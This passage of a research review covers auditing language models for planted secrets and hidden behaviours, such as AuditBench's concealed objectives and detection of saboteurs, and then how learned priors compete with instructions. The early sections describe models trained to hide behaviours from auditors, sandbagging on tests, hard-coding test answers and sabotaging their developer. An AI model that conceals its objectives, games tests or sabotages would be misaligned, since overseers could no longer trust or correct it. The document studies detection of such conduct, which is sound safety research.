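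The researchers then gave a smaller language model one exchange with the secret-keeper, along with the output of the tool they were testing, and asked it to guess the secret. They also told it what kind of secret to look for, which real auditors would not know. On ordinary questions, readings from the logit lens and sparse autoencoders improved its guesses in most settings. The same readings from a model without the secret generally did not help, so the improvement came from something the training had added. *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability* (2025) gives an example from a similar model with the secret word "smile". While the model was giving hints, the logit lens assigned "smile" a high probability at layers 30–37, although the word never appeared in the reply.

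When the researchers asked for the secret directly, the best methods relied only on the model's text. They either began the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had the model write the user's next message, because it had learned to keep the secret only when writing as the assistant. With these methods, the guesser found the coded instruction and the user's gender more than 90% of the time. Internal readings helped less, and almost nothing revealed the secret word. Cywiński and colleagues explain that a model can refuse a direct question without recalling its secret, so the activations may not contain it. An auditor who wants to read a secret should therefore ask for something that requires the model to use it.

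Karvonen and colleagues tried their activation oracles on the same kinds of secret. An oracle named the secret word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier method that used internal readings. For the coded instruction, the figures were 59% and 52%. The oracles matched or beat the best prompting methods on two of the three secrets. They also needed only one question, whereas researchers had adjusted the earlier methods for each secret.

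### AuditBench

Most of these results come from a handful of models, so a tool might look good only because it suits one of them. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for *AuditBench*, each with one of 14 planted behaviours. Some behaviours are easy to notice, such as constant flattery. Others appear only in certain situations, such as a subtle preference for Russia's interests in policy discussions. The researchers made four versions of Llama 3.3 70B for each behaviour. They planted it with either example conversations or documents describing it, then used one of two methods to train the model not to reveal it. The milder method used example replies that kept the behaviour secret, and the stronger one also penalised replies that revealed it.

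An agent built on Claude Haiku 4.5 investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools, submitting ten guesses per run. A run succeeded if any guess was right. By default, the agent could only chat with the model and set its instructions. The table shows the success rates the study reports when other tools were added.

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses activations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
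| None | no | 35.5% |
| Model continues plain text, with many automatically written prompts | no | 58.0% |
| Model writes the user's message, with many automatically written prompts | no | 53.2% |
| Model continues a reply begun for it, with many automatically written prompts | no | 51.6% |
| The same three methods, with the agent writing the prompts | no | 34.5–35.0% |
| Conversations collected by Petri, an automated testing program | no | 30.9% |
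| Steering towards honesty | yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools did best because their prompts were automatic. When the agent had to write its own prompts for text continuation, it never used the tool in two thirds of runs. Steering models towards honesty did harm because they often admitted to faults they didn't have, which the agent then wasted time investigating.

The five tools that used activations were steering towards honesty, another form of steering, the logit lens, sparse autoencoders and activation oracles. They helped only with the easiest models, which had learned the behaviour from documents and received the milder training against revealing it. On these models, the tools had an average success rate of 46.9%, compared with 40.2% for ordinary chat. When the behaviour came from example conversations, the rate was about 34% with or without the tools. After the stronger training,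 the tools did 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points worse than chat alone. This training taught the models to keep the behaviour out of their replies and did not target the activations, so the tools may have done worse because they distracted the agent, not because the behaviour could no longer be read from the activations.

A tool with a low average score can still be useful for finding a particular behaviour. One model was sceptical of AI regulation, but only when discussing specific laws. Using chat alone, the agent found this in 1 run out of 16. Sparse autoencoders raised this to 8, because features for AI governance and criticism of government led the agent to ask about policy. Activation oracles raised it to 14, and two of the prompting tools raised it to 15. Another model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers, and the agent never found this with tools that used activations.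 But when the model had to write the user's messages, it wrote as users who said they worked at Anthropic, and the agent found the behaviour in 14 or 15 runs out of 16.

Sometimes a tool found the evidence, but the agent did not recognize what it meant. One model wrote fake solutions to impossible programming problems by hard-coding the expected test answers. A sparse autoencoder showed features for the input and output formats of competition problems, but agents then asked general questions about coding. AuditBench therefore measures a tool together with the agent that uses it. Haiku 4.5 is a fairly small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect more capable agents may need less help using their tools.

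Prompting also failed in an auditing game that Sheshadri and colleagues cite. Some models in the game were sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test, and investigators with access only to the models' replies could not identify which ones.

Most of these tests include no innocent models, so they don't penalise an auditor who suspects everyone. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) included two. A person working with an automated agent examined five models and identified the three that researchers had trained to sabotage Anthropic, without flagging the two harmless ones. That is encouraging, but the saboteurs had no training in concealment, and two harmless models are too few to estimate the rate of false alarms well. An auditor who wrongly accused half of all innocent models would still clear both a quarter of the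 time.

### Do planted objectives resemble ones that arise unaided?

Planted objectives are probably easier to read in one respect. Researchers usually add them with a short burst of training on a single subject, which can leave a strong trace in the activations even when the model is doing something unrelated. For an earlier draft of their paper, Cywiński and colleagues trained their models on the secret word and the user's gender without mixing in ordinary conversations, and internal readings were unrealistically good at finding the secret word. They then added ten times as many unrelated examples as examples about the secret. That should weaken the trace, but an objective that developed gradually over months of varied training might be spread more widely and harder still to find.

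The model in the 2025 auditing game had also read an English description of the flaws it exploited, and half of the AuditBench models had read about their own behaviour. An NLA or a sparse autoencoder might find such an objective because the model had learned words for it. CoinRun's agent, by contrast, learned to run right without any text describing that goal. If a language model learned an objective in a similar way, it might have no convenient phrase for the verbaliser to write down. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also worry that some information in activations may be impossible to put into words.

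In other respects, planted objectives may be harder to find. Researchers trained many of these models to hide what was wrong with them, whereas an accidental objective might be visible in ordinary replies. Training can also make readings of a model's internals less reliable, so a tool that works on one planted model may not work on the next.

AuditBench gives a rough idea of how much such differences matter. Averaged across tools, audits succeeded 51.3% of the time on models that had learned from documents and received the milder training, and 22.2% of the time on models that had learned from conversations and received the stronger training. Both groups started from the same base model and had the same 14 behaviours. If the method of planting can more than halve the success rate, no single figure from these tests is a good estimate of how often an audit would find an objective that nobody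 planted.

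## How often learned priors beat explicit instructions

Knowing what a model has learned doesn't tell us how firmly it will keep to it, but researchers can measure this from its answers. They give the model a rule, a piece of evidence or a definition that contradicts a learned prior, and count how often it still answers according to the prior. The results range from almost never to almost always, and much of the variation comes from differences in what contradicted the prior.

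### Rules that contradict a habit

Some early evidence came from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest to find tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones, whose results appeared in 2023. One winning task asked models to end a familiar saying with a different word, and larger models were more likely to give the usual ending. Another task redefined symbols. For example, when a prompt redefined π as 462 and asked for its first digit, larger models were more likely to answer 3 instead of 4.

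In 2023, McCoy and colleagues tested GPT-4 on a simple cipher. It decoded 51% of messages correctly when the original text was a likely sentence, but only 13% when it was an unlikely one, although the decoding rule was the same. In 2024, they tested o1, an OpenAI model trained to reason before answering. It was more accurate than GPT-4 but still did better when the original text was likely.

Wang (2026), in *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets*, uses log-odds to measure a prior's influence even on answers that come out right. One prompt contains a glossary that defines "doctor" as "forest", then asks for a word related to "doctor". The answer that follows the glossary is "forest", and the habitual one is "hospital". A control prompt is identical except that it redefines a word with weak associations, such as "class", and asks about that word instead. For each prompt, Wang computes

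S = ln P(forest) − ln P(hospital)

and defines interference as the average S over several control words minus the S for "doctor". In Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model, the average control score was 16.64 and the score for "doctor" was 8.03, so the interference was 8.61. With "doctor", "forest" was still about 3,000 times as likely as "hospital". In the control, it was about 17 million times as likely. The glossary won easily in both cases, and a test of accuracy would have found no effect of the prior at all.

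Wang repeated this with 176 redefinitions in 11 versions of open models with 1 to 9 billion parameters. The table's last column expresses the interference as the factor by which it reduced the odds of the redefined answer.

| Kind of redefinition | Example | Habitual answer | Average interference | Odds divided by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opposite | "small" means "big" | tiny | 1.16 | 3 |
| Technical meaning | "thread" means "process" | sewing | 2.54 | 13 |
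| Other sense of an ambiguous word | "jaguar" means "car" | animal | 2.66 | 14 |
| Unrelated word | "doctor" means "forest" | hospital | 3.97 | 53 |

The figure for opposites may be low partly because those prompts asked for a synonym, while the others asked for a related word. Interference was positive on average in every model, but about a fifth of individual prompts showed none.

These results are also evidence about whether an instruction adds a fixed amount to the log-odds or shrinks the prior. Wang measured how strongly each model preferred the habitual answer when the prompt contained no redefinition. If a redefinition only added a fixed amount, a prior 10 log-odds stronger should raise interference by about 10. After controlling for word frequency and other factors, Wang found an increase of only about 1.1. Redefinitions therefore seem to remove most of a strong prior, which fits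 shrinking better than adding. The evidence isn't conclusive, because errors in measuring the priors would also weaken the relationship between prior strength and interference, and opposites showed no clear relationship.

In a text version of the Stroop test, the prior changed the final answer much more often. Hou, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *CogBattery*, gave 54 open models a colour word with a written label for its ink colour and asked for the label. When the word and the label matched, the models were right 92.6% of the time. When they conflicted, accuracy fell to 55.5%, and 37.6% of answers were the word the models should have ignored. In an earlier study, people's accuracy fell only from 97.6% to 92.5%.

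Most of this gap came from smaller models. Among the nine models with 27 billion parameters or more, conflict reduced accuracy by only 4.3 percentage points more than it did in people, and the 95% interval for that difference (−3.1 to 14.2) includes zero. Only three of the nine lost more accuracy than people did. The comparison is loose because the people saw coloured words and had to respond quickly, and they weren't tested on the text version. Hou and colleagues tested no closed models, so the figures don't cover the strongest systems of 2026.

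### Pictures that contradict a familiar fact

The five-legged dog is harder than a rule in a prompt because the model has to get the contradicting fact from a picture instead of from words. Vo and colleagues tested five models in 2025: Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 3.7, GPT-4.1, o3 and o4-mini. All five scored 100% on questions about unaltered subjects. On the main benchmark, they averaged 17.05%, and 75.7% of their answers matched the usual version of the subject or the surrounding pattern.

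Even the 17% figure somewhat overstates performance, because one of the seven tasks consists of yes-or-no questions about optical illusions, half of them in their original form, and guessing scores 50% on it. The average for the five tasks that involve counting parts of familiar things (animals, logos, flags, chess pieces and game boards) was about 9%, and the score for counting animals' legs was 2%.

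Telling the models to ignore what they knew about the subject and go only by the image raised average accuracy to just 18.92%, and asking them to double-check their answers raised it to 19.75%. Reminding the models of the subject by writing its name, such as "Adidas", at the top of the picture lowered accuracy to 12.56%, a change more than twice as large as the one from telling them to go only by the image.

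To test a more specific hint, Vo and colleagues showed o4-mini two example pictures, one of a normal animal and one of an animal with an extra leg. They described the pictures' labels as verified and said that the animal in question had an unusual number of legs. The share of o4-mini's answers that gave the usual number fell from 97% to 13%, but its accuracy rose only from 0.2% to 8% because most answers were now some other wrong number. With the same help, GPT-4.1's accuracy rose from 10% to 61%.

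Even after the hint ruled out the usual answer, o4-mini still couldn't count the legs, or couldn't use its count, so the prior wasn't its only problem. Wrong answers that match the usual count are therefore weaker evidence that the model would be right without the prior, because a model that can't make out the legs may also fall back on the usual number. People given a limited time scored between about 45% and 96% on the benchmark, so the pictures weren't impossible.

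Two later models from 2025 still got most answers wrong, with Grok-4 scoring 17.7% and GPT-5 scoring 30.7%. GPT-5's improvement came largely from questions about chess pieces, which it got right 85% of the time, compared with 5% for questions about legs. These scores don't cover models released in 2026, which may do much better.

### Why studies of written evidence disagree

Models often rely too heavily on evidence from written documents. ClashEval, a 2024 benchmark, tested models with documents in which researchers had altered a fact. Even when a model's own answer was correct, it adopted the document's wrong one more than 60% of the time, though less often when the altered fact was highly implausible.

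Other studies of documents have reached very different figures. Longpre and colleagues (2021) found that models kept to their trained answer about 47% of the time when a passage contradicted it. Xie and colleagues (2024) found that models switched to the document's answer about 96% of the time. Jeripity Venkata (2026) argues in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* that such studies put models in different situations and so did not measure the same thing.

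In the first situation, the model sees a single document and a question. On this account, how convincing the document is matters most. Longpre and colleagues replaced a name in an existing passage, which left other details that still fitted the original name, whereas Xie and colleagues used passages written to support the false answer. In the second situation, the model has already given its own answer when the document arrives, and the strength of its parametric knowledge becomes important. In the third, the prompt includes an instruction about which source to use, and this instruction outweighs almost everything else.

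To test the account, Jeripity Venkata asked five models 450 factual questions, mostly about films and other creative works, such as who directed a film. Each question came with a one-sentence document that gave a different answer, and the table shows how often the models adopted that answer. "Obscure" questions are the third whose subjects had the fewest Wikipedia page views, and "famous" questions are the third whose subjects had the most. For the last column, Jeripity Venkata used 100 of the questions, told the models to use their own knowledge, and warned them that the document might contain errors.

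| Model | Document only: obscure / famous | After the model's own answer: obscure / famous | Told to use own knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% / 99% | 95% / 72% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 99% / 99% | 95% / 71% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% / 97% | 96% / 95% | 12% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 95% / 72% | 85% / 54% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 97% / 94% | 64% / 43% | 71% |

When the prompt instead said to use only the document, all five models adopted its answer essentially every time.

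In the second situation, Claude was less likely to adopt the document's answer for more famous films. The log-odds of adopting it fell by 0.391 for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of page views. Ten times as many views is an increase of about 2.3 units, which multiplies the odds by e^(−0.391 × 2.3), or about 0.41. If Claude adopted the document's answer 90% of the time for one film, this relationship implies a rate of about 79% for a film with ten times the views.

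This is good evidence that the set-up matters, even in recent models. Small details matter too. When a single message told GPT-5.5 that it had previously given a certain answer, it adopted the document's answer 98% of the time. When that answer appeared as its own earlier turn in the conversation, the figure fell to 84%. But the earlier answer is then part of the prompt, so some of the resistance may come from a tendency to stay consistent with the conversation rather than from the weights.

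The account has other weaknesses. Jeripity Venkata did not vary how convincing the documents were, so the explanation of the 47% and 96% figures remains a conjecture. The models knew only 40–62% of the answers beforehand, and when they didn't know one, switching to the document's answer meant giving up only a guess. A model that didn't adopt the document's answer also didn't always keep its own. After committing to an answer, DeepSeek gave neither in about a quarter of its replies. Resisting a document can also be sensible, as when Llama rejected one that named an Assyrian king from about 1800 BCE as the father of Rand Paul, a living American politician.

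The models obeyed "use only the document" almost perfectly, while a similar instruction added less than two points for the five-legged dog. This is probably because the document states the competing answer in words, so the model only has to copy it. The model has to work out a leg count from the picture, and little of that information may reach the answer. Most of the models also adopted the document's answer without being told to, so the instruction could make little difference. The clearest sign that it helped is Llama's result for famous facts, where the document alone succeeded only 72% of the time.

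### Definitions that contradict their labels

Social scientists often ask language models to sort texts into categories using a codebook that defines each one. High accuracy doesn't show that a model uses the definitions, because it may already associate a label such as "rally" with the right sort of text. To distinguish between these explanations, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, moved every definition to a different label. For example, the definition of a march might appear under "rally". A model that follows the codebook should then call a march a "rally", while one that relies on the labels' ordinary meanings will call it a "march".

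The texts were news reports of protests in the United States, reports of political violence in Pakistan, and sentences from party manifestos. The table shows the results for Mistral-7B, averaged over ten rearrangements of the definitions.

| Texts | Follows the new definition | Keeps the original label | Another label | Invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US protests | 11% | 56% | 32% | 1% |
| Violence in Pakistan | 13% | 21% | 65% | 1% |
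| Party manifestos | 3% | 30% | 58% | 9% |

Further training on texts that people had labelled made two small models more accurate with the ordinary codebook. With the rearranged codebook, it increased the share of original labels in all six combinations of model and texts, by 5 to 29 percentage points. It reliably increased use of the new definitions in only one combination, by 2 points. This is unsurprising, since every training example used the original labels, but it means that researchers can infer little from improved accuracy about whether a model will adapt when they revise a definition.

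Examples in the prompt had much more influence than definitions. Mishra and colleagues rearranged all the definitions but gave Mistral similar texts with their original labels as examples. Its weighted F1 score under the new definitions was about 0.02. This score runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrongly assigned labels. Relabelling the same examples to match the new definitions raised the score to between 0.49 and 0.70.

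The test is harsh, because a person who found the description of a march under the heading "rally" might reasonably suspect a misprint. In *Do LLMs Adhere to Label Definitions?* (2025), GPT-4 sometimes declined to choose a label when the definitions conflicted, apparently for a similar reason. A prior for the original label also can't explain all of the many answers in the "another label" column. Some probably reflect confusion, and some reflect the difficulty of the task, since Mistral made many mistakes with the ordinary codebook too.

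When the definitions are all plausible, models do respond to them. In *Measuring Definition Sensitivity in LLM Annotation of Social Science Concepts*, Mamaev, Vergani and colleagues (2026) collected competing definitions that researchers use for six contested concepts, including protest, terrorism and hate speech. The definitions of protest, for example, differ on whether labour strikes count. Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B and Claude Sonnet 5 labelled the same texts under each definition. The researchers also paraphrased some definitions without altering their rules, to measure how much of the change in labels was due to wording alone.

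Changing the definition altered 2.9% to 61.0% of the labels, depending on the concept and the model, while paraphrasing altered 1.4% to 22.2%. In every case, changing the definition had 1.8 to 7.0 times the effect of paraphrasing.

This is evidence against the idea that models ignore definitions, but the changed labels aren't necessarily correct. The 61% came from Claude Sonnet 5's labels for fake news. Some of those definitions depend on facts about the news outlet, which the single-sentence texts didn't contain, and under almost every prompt the model gave nearly all the texts the same label. The 61% is therefore weak evidence of how the model applied the definitions to individual texts.

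The two studies are compatible. Deciding whether a strike counts as a protest requires only a small departure from the word's usual meaning, whereas calling a march a "rally" because the codebook says so means going against the label itself. The models in the second study were also newer, and mostly larger, than those in the first. No one has run both tests on the same models, so it isn't clear how much of the difference comes from the models and how much from the size of the conflict.

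Instructions can also conflict with each other. Developers train models to give the system prompt, which the developer writes, priority over user messages. In 2025, Geng and colleagues gave six models conflicting instructions from the two sources, including some about simple formatting. The models did not reliably follow the system prompt. They tended to favour certain kinds of requirement regardless of the source, which is itself a learned prior. Appeals to authority or expertise affected the models more than the priority assigned to the system prompt.

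### Do larger models override priors better?

Larger models usually know more, so their priors may be stronger, but they also tend to be better at following instructions. Either effect can be the larger one. Suppose a large model has a prior of +6 log-odds toward the habitual answer, and an instruction shifts it by −4. The model will still give the habitual answer 88% of the time. A small model with a prior of +3 and a shift of −2 would give it 73% of the time, so the large model looks worse even though the instruction affects it more. If the instruction shifted the large model by −8 instead, it would give the habitual answer 12% of the time.

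Experiments have found that larger models can be either better or worse at overriding learned priors. In 2023, Jerry Wei and colleagues showed models examples with reversed labels, so that "positive" marked negative reviews. Large models learned to reverse their answers, while small ones kept to the labels' ordinary meanings. But larger models did worse on tasks from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest held at about the same time. Later tests found that even larger models improved again on several of those tasks.

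In Wang's study, larger models showed less interference from redefined words, though the largest had only 9 billion parameters. The *CogBattery* results suggest the same trend. With altered pictures, however, larger models gave the habitual answer more often. The 7-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-VL gave it 53% of the time and the 72-billion-parameter version 68%, while accuracy fell from 16.6% to 13.9%. In a second family, Pixtral, the larger model also gave it more often, but accuracy rose slightly.

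What a model was trained to do can matter more than its size. Moondream-2B, a tiny model trained to point at and count objects, got 74% of the leg counts right. The effect of post-training also depends on the form of the request. Wei and colleagues found that models trained to follow instructions were worse at adopting reversed labels from examples, but Wang found that such models had less trouble with explicit redefinitions, by 0.74 log-odds on average. One plausible reason is that this training rewards models for obeying stated rules and, when no rule is stated, for using words in their normal sense.

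A larger model did better with rearranged codebooks on only some datasets. In a smaller test of 200 texts per dataset, Llama-3.3-70B followed the new definitions more often than Mistral-7B on protests (24.5% against 16.5%) and on violence in Pakistan (24.5% against 6%). On party manifestos, Llama never followed them and kept the original label 49.5% of the time, compared with 28.5% for Mistral. The models come from different families, so they differ in more than size.

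### Does step-by-step reasoning help?

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering has a chance to notice a conflict and check it. Vo and colleagues found that on a subset of their questions about altered pictures, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning to about 40%, then declined. The habitual answer became less common as the reasoning got longer, even where accuracy was falling, so a growing share of the errors were of other kinds. The decline doesn't prove that long reasoning causes mistakes, because models may reason longest about the pictures they find hardest.

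Models also often skipped the check. o3 used no reasoning on 36% of the questions. When o4-mini could use tools to crop and enlarge the pictures, it did so for only 30% of them. Its accuracy was 52% when it used the tools and 25% overall, though tool use was left to the model, so these may have been easier pictures. A strong prior can make a model confident in a wrong answer and therefore less likely to examine the picture closely.

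Reasoning can also reinforce the prior. In 2025, Jang and colleagues gave reasoning models well-known mathematics problems and puzzles with a condition changed. The models sometimes rewrote the new condition and solved the familiar problem instead. In some cases, their reasoning included the unusual condition but then treated it as a mistake. When Vo and colleagues gave o4-mini example pictures, its reasoning likewise included doubts about the label on the five-legged animal, even when the prompt described the label as verified.

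This suspicion has some basis, because an odd condition in a standard problem is often the user's mistake. A model may therefore have learned a prior that odd conditions in prompts are mistakes, as well as priors about dogs or puzzles. If so, telling it that the condition is intended should help. The explicit hint about an unusual number of legs stopped most of o4-mini's habitual answers, but the model still did not count the legs correctly.

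## What happens inside a model when a prior and an instruction conflict

Most of these tests recorded only the model's answer. If a model gives the habitual answer after a user has ruled it out, the instruction may have had no effect on the part of the network that produces the habit, acted too late, or even made the habitual answer more likely by naming it. The log-odds account doesn't distinguish these cases because it doesn't specify where in the network a prior or an instruction acts. Researchers have begun to distinguish them by reading and altering activations.

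### Recall and copying

Suppose a prompt ends with "The Eiffel Tower is located in". MLPs at the words "Eiffel Tower" add facts about the tower to the residual stream there. Attention layers are made up of heads, each with its own way of choosing which positions to read. At the end of the prompt, some heads pick out the tower's location and raise the score of "Paris". If an earlier sentence claims that the tower is in Tokyo, heads can also copy "Tokyo" from that sentence.

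*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) reports that Zhuoran Jin and colleagues identified two kinds of attention heads in 2024. Memory heads retrieve what the model learned in training, and context heads retrieve information from the prompt. Removing some of these heads shifted the model's preference between the two sources, which fits the simplest log-odds account well. With invented numbers, if memory heads add 5 to the score of "Paris" and context heads add 6 to the score of "Tokyo", the log-odds of "Paris" over "Tokyo" are −1. Removing context heads that supply 2 of the 6 raises the log-odds to +1, and the model outputs "Paris".

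Later work cast doubt on the idea that each head has a fixed role. In 2025, Gaotang Li and colleagues reported that influential heads often promoted both answers, and that heads changed roles when the researchers altered the conflict slightly. A head that looks like a context head on one set of prompts may therefore act differently on another.

Attention has to carry a recalled fact to the end of the prompt, so saying that MLPs recall and attention copies also oversimplifies. The simple competition account assumes that the two pathways don't affect each other. If the sentence about Tokyo also weakened the recall of "Paris", adding up contributions measured separately would give the wrong total.

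### A picture recognised too late

Paraselli and colleagues found that this kind of weakening happens mostly when the subject is named rather than pictured. They gave vision-language models a false written statement about a person, building or artwork, then the subject's name or picture, then a question. They used only cases where the model recognised the subject and answered correctly without the false statement. The table shows how often some of the models kept to their learned answer.

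| Model | Question | Subject named | Subject pictured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | Country of a building | 2% | 83% |
| Gemma-3-12B | Artist of a work | 6% | 37% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Artist of a work | 4% | 52% |
| Ministral-3-8B | Artist of a work | 26% | 75% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | Country of a building | 35% | 56% |
| Gemma-3-27B | Artist of a work | 13% | 7% |

The gap was close to zero for birth years in most models. Gemma-3-27B showed almost no gap or a small one in the opposite direction. Size alone can't explain Gemma's result, because the much larger Qwen model still had a gap on some questions.

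The proposed explanation is timing. The model identifies a named subject almost immediately, so it can connect the subject with the false statement and suppress recall of the learned fact. The model needs many layers to represent a pictured subject in much the same way as a named one, and by then the MLPs have already supplied the learned fact.

Paraselli and colleagues measured M, the log-odds of the learned answer over the answer in the prompt. When they switched off the MLPs at the subject's position, five neighbouring layers at a time, M fell much further if the subject was given as a picture than if it was named. The largest drops came in early layers in two models and between layers 9 and 14 in Ministral. The learned answer therefore depended more on these MLPs when the subject was a picture. Either recall from names is always weaker, or the false statement in the prompt had suppressed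 that recall.

The researchers separated these possibilities by blocking the subject's tokens from attending to the false statement, while letting the rest of the prompt attend to it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that recall normally adds 4 to M, the statement reduces this to 1, and copying subtracts 6. The unaltered model then has M = 1 − 6 = −5. Blocking restores recall to full strength, so M rises to 4 − 6 = −2. Putting back the MLP outputs from the unaltered run should then return M to −5. If the statement did not suppress recall, blocking would not increase the MLPs' contribution to M.

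For names, M rose sharply when the researchers blocked the attention, and restoring the original MLP outputs removed most of the rise. For pictures, blocking made little difference. These results are good causal evidence that text in a prompt can weaken recall as well as offer a competing answer. They also better fit the version of the log-odds account in which the prompt shrinks the prior than the version in which it subtracts a fixed amount.

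If the model fails on pictures only because it recognises them late, making the subject available earlier should help. The researchers copied a picture's activations from a later layer back into the first layer, so that the recognised subject passed through the whole network. The rate of learned answers fell close to the rate for names. However, this intervention also gives the first layer activations unlike those it normally receives, so it is weaker evidence about ordinary runs than the blocking experiment.

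Another test suggests that the match between the question and the statement matters as well as speed. The researchers replaced the name in the false statement with a picture, as in "The entity pictured is located in Tokyo". This made models keep to the learned answer more often when the question named the subject, but less often when the question used the same picture as the statement. In that case, they kept to it about as rarely as when the statement and question both used names. The drop was smaller when the question used a different picture of the same subject. A model can easily match two copies of one picture even before it has worked out what they show.

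Asking models to reason step by step narrowed the gap between pictures and names only in Gemma, from 27 to 16 percentage points, and mainly because Gemma kept to learned answers more often with names. The gap hardly changed in Ministral and grew slightly in Qwen. Reasoning should have removed the delay, because a model can write down the subject's name and then read it as text. Either the models didn't use their reasoning this way, or the delay isn't the whole problem.

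The prompts in this study told models to use both the given information and their own knowledge, so the experiments tested a prior against evidence, not against an instruction to set the prior aside. The five-legged dog also reverses the arrangement, because the contradicting fact is in the picture. The timing account would extend naturally to the dog if the model counted the legs too late to affect its recall of "four", but these experiments didn't look for such a delay.

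### Forbidding a word by naming it

Rana (2026), in *Semantic Gravity Wells*, measured how often bans such as "Do not say Paris" fail in Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model. The 2,500 test prompts each had one expected word X as the answer, including the ends of idioms ("Spill the" for "beans"), facts and surreal sentences. Rana first measured the pressure towards X, which is the probability that the model answers with X when nobody has forbidden it:

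P₀ = Σ P(v) × P(the word ends after v), summed over spellings v of X

The second factor excludes longer words, such as "Parisian". Suppose "Paris" has a probability of 0.80 and the word ends there 95% of the time, while "PARIS" has a probability of 0.05 and ends there 90% of the time. The pressure is then (0.80 × 0.95) + (0.05 × 0.90), or about 0.81.

Rana then added the instruction not to use X and sampled 16 answers to each prompt. In the table, the log-odds before the instruction are for the middle of each pressure range, and the log-odds after it come from the share of answers that used X.

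| Pressure | Prompts | Answers using the forbidden word | Log-odds before the ban | Log-odds after the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.2 | 1,004 | 5% | −2.2 | −2.9 | −0.7 |
| 0.2 to 0.4 | 165 | 14% | −0.8 | −1.8 | −1.0 |
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 146 | 21% | 0 | −1.3 | −1.3 |
| 0.6 to 0.8 | 282 | 22% | 0.8 | −1.3 | −2.1 |
| 0.8 to 1 | 903 | 44% | 2.2 | −0.2 | −2.4 |

Bans failed more often when the prior was stronger, as the log-odds account predicts. The change in log-odds, shown in the last column, also grew with the prior. That would happen if a ban scaled the prior down, whereas subtracting a fixed amount would make the column constant. This calculation is rough, and a mixture of prompts where the ban worked well and prompts where it barely worked could produce the same pattern.

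Bans seem to have a mixture of strong and weak effects. Rana counted a ban as a failure if the model's most likely answer contained the forbidden word. At a pressure of 0.8 or more, the ban lowered the word's probability by an average of 0.90 in the 465 successes, but by only 0.19 in the 438 failures. Part of this difference follows from the definition of failure, since a word must stay fairly probable to be the top answer. But the definition doesn't explain why the same instruction worked so much better on some prompts than on others with equal pressure.

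Before the ban, the forbidden word's first token had an average probability of 0.94 in the failures and 0.93 in the successes. With the ban, the averages were 0.86 and 0.22, a change in log-odds of roughly −0.9 for the failures and −3.9 for the successes. The log-odds account can describe both results, but it can't predict which prompts will fail, because it gives no way to calculate an instruction's contribution in advance. Pressure alone doesn't explain most of the variation between individual prompts.

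Mentioning the word sometimes backfired. In 27% of failures, the ban made the forbidden word more likely. It also did so in 13% of successes, but not by enough to make the word the top answer. Backfiring was typical of failures at low pressure, which were rare. In those failures, the word's probability rose by 0.41 on average. In 40% of all failures, the ban lowered the probability by more than 0.1, but not by enough to prevent the failure. In the remaining third, it made little difference.

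The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 90% of failures and 93% of successes, so this difference in attention doesn't appear to explain the failures. These figures come from a corrected version of the study, for which Rana reran all the experiments. The first version had several errors, including no check of the successes.

Failures and successes began to differ at about layer 22 of the model's 28 layers, which Rana numbers from 0 to 27. At the last layer, for prompts with high pressure, the MLP added 12.4 to the forbidden word's score in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention subtracted 0.8 and 1.2 respectively. Without the ban, the contributions were nearly identical in the two groups. A successful ban therefore seems to work partly by reducing how much the MLP raises the word's score, much as text weakened factual recall in the experiments on named subjects.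 The contributions add up to the final score, as the log-odds account assumes, but the instruction changes the size of the terms that favour the habit.

Rana also replaced the activation at the answer position with the one from a run without the ban. Doing this at layers 0 to 17 had almost no effect, because later layers could still get information about the ban from elsewhere in the prompt. From layer 18 onwards, it raised the forbidden word's probability in successes, by up to 0.38 at the last layer. The last-layer increase follows automatically, because copying the final activation also copies the prediction, but the pattern across layers shows that the ban's effect builds up late at this position. In failures, the replacement lowered the word's probability by up to 0.15, as if the ban had primed it. But Rana balanced this smaller sample across levels of pressure, so it contained a larger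 share of the rare failures in which bans backfire.

### What an instruction puts in the J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* also reports experiments on Claude in which mentioning a concept activated it. The researchers asked models to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while concentrating on something else, such as citrus fruits. The J-lens, which lists words an activation would tend to make the model say, showed "orange" partway through "crookedly", although nothing about citrus appeared in the copied sentence.

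When the researchers told a model that a concept was irrelevant to the task, the concept appeared in the lens in some trials, though much less often than when they told the model to concentrate on it. It almost never appeared when the prompt contained neither instruction. The researchers compare this to the white-bear experiment. But the prompt without an instruction also didn't mention the concept, so either the instruction or the mention alone could explain the difference. To separate the two, they also tried mentioning the concept without any instruction.

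In two of the three tasks, merely mentioning a concept had almost as much effect as telling the model to concentrate on it. The concept appeared in the lens about as often when the model was told "Do not think about" it as when it was merely mentioned, so the prohibition may have simply failed to undo the effect of the word rather than provoked the thought. Calling the concept irrelevant reduced its presence well below the level for a bare mention in every model tested, which shows that an instruction can reduce a concept's presence. The third task, silently counting characters, gave different results, perhaps because it was harder and the instructions were less clear.

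Another experiment tested whether instructions change anything besides the J-space. The researchers showed the model JavaScript code and told it to imagine it was written in Python. "Python" rose in the J-lens. They also trained a probe to distinguish real Python from JavaScript and removed the part of the probe that lay in the J-space. They repeated the test with verb tense, part of speech and capital letters, using 24 examples of each.

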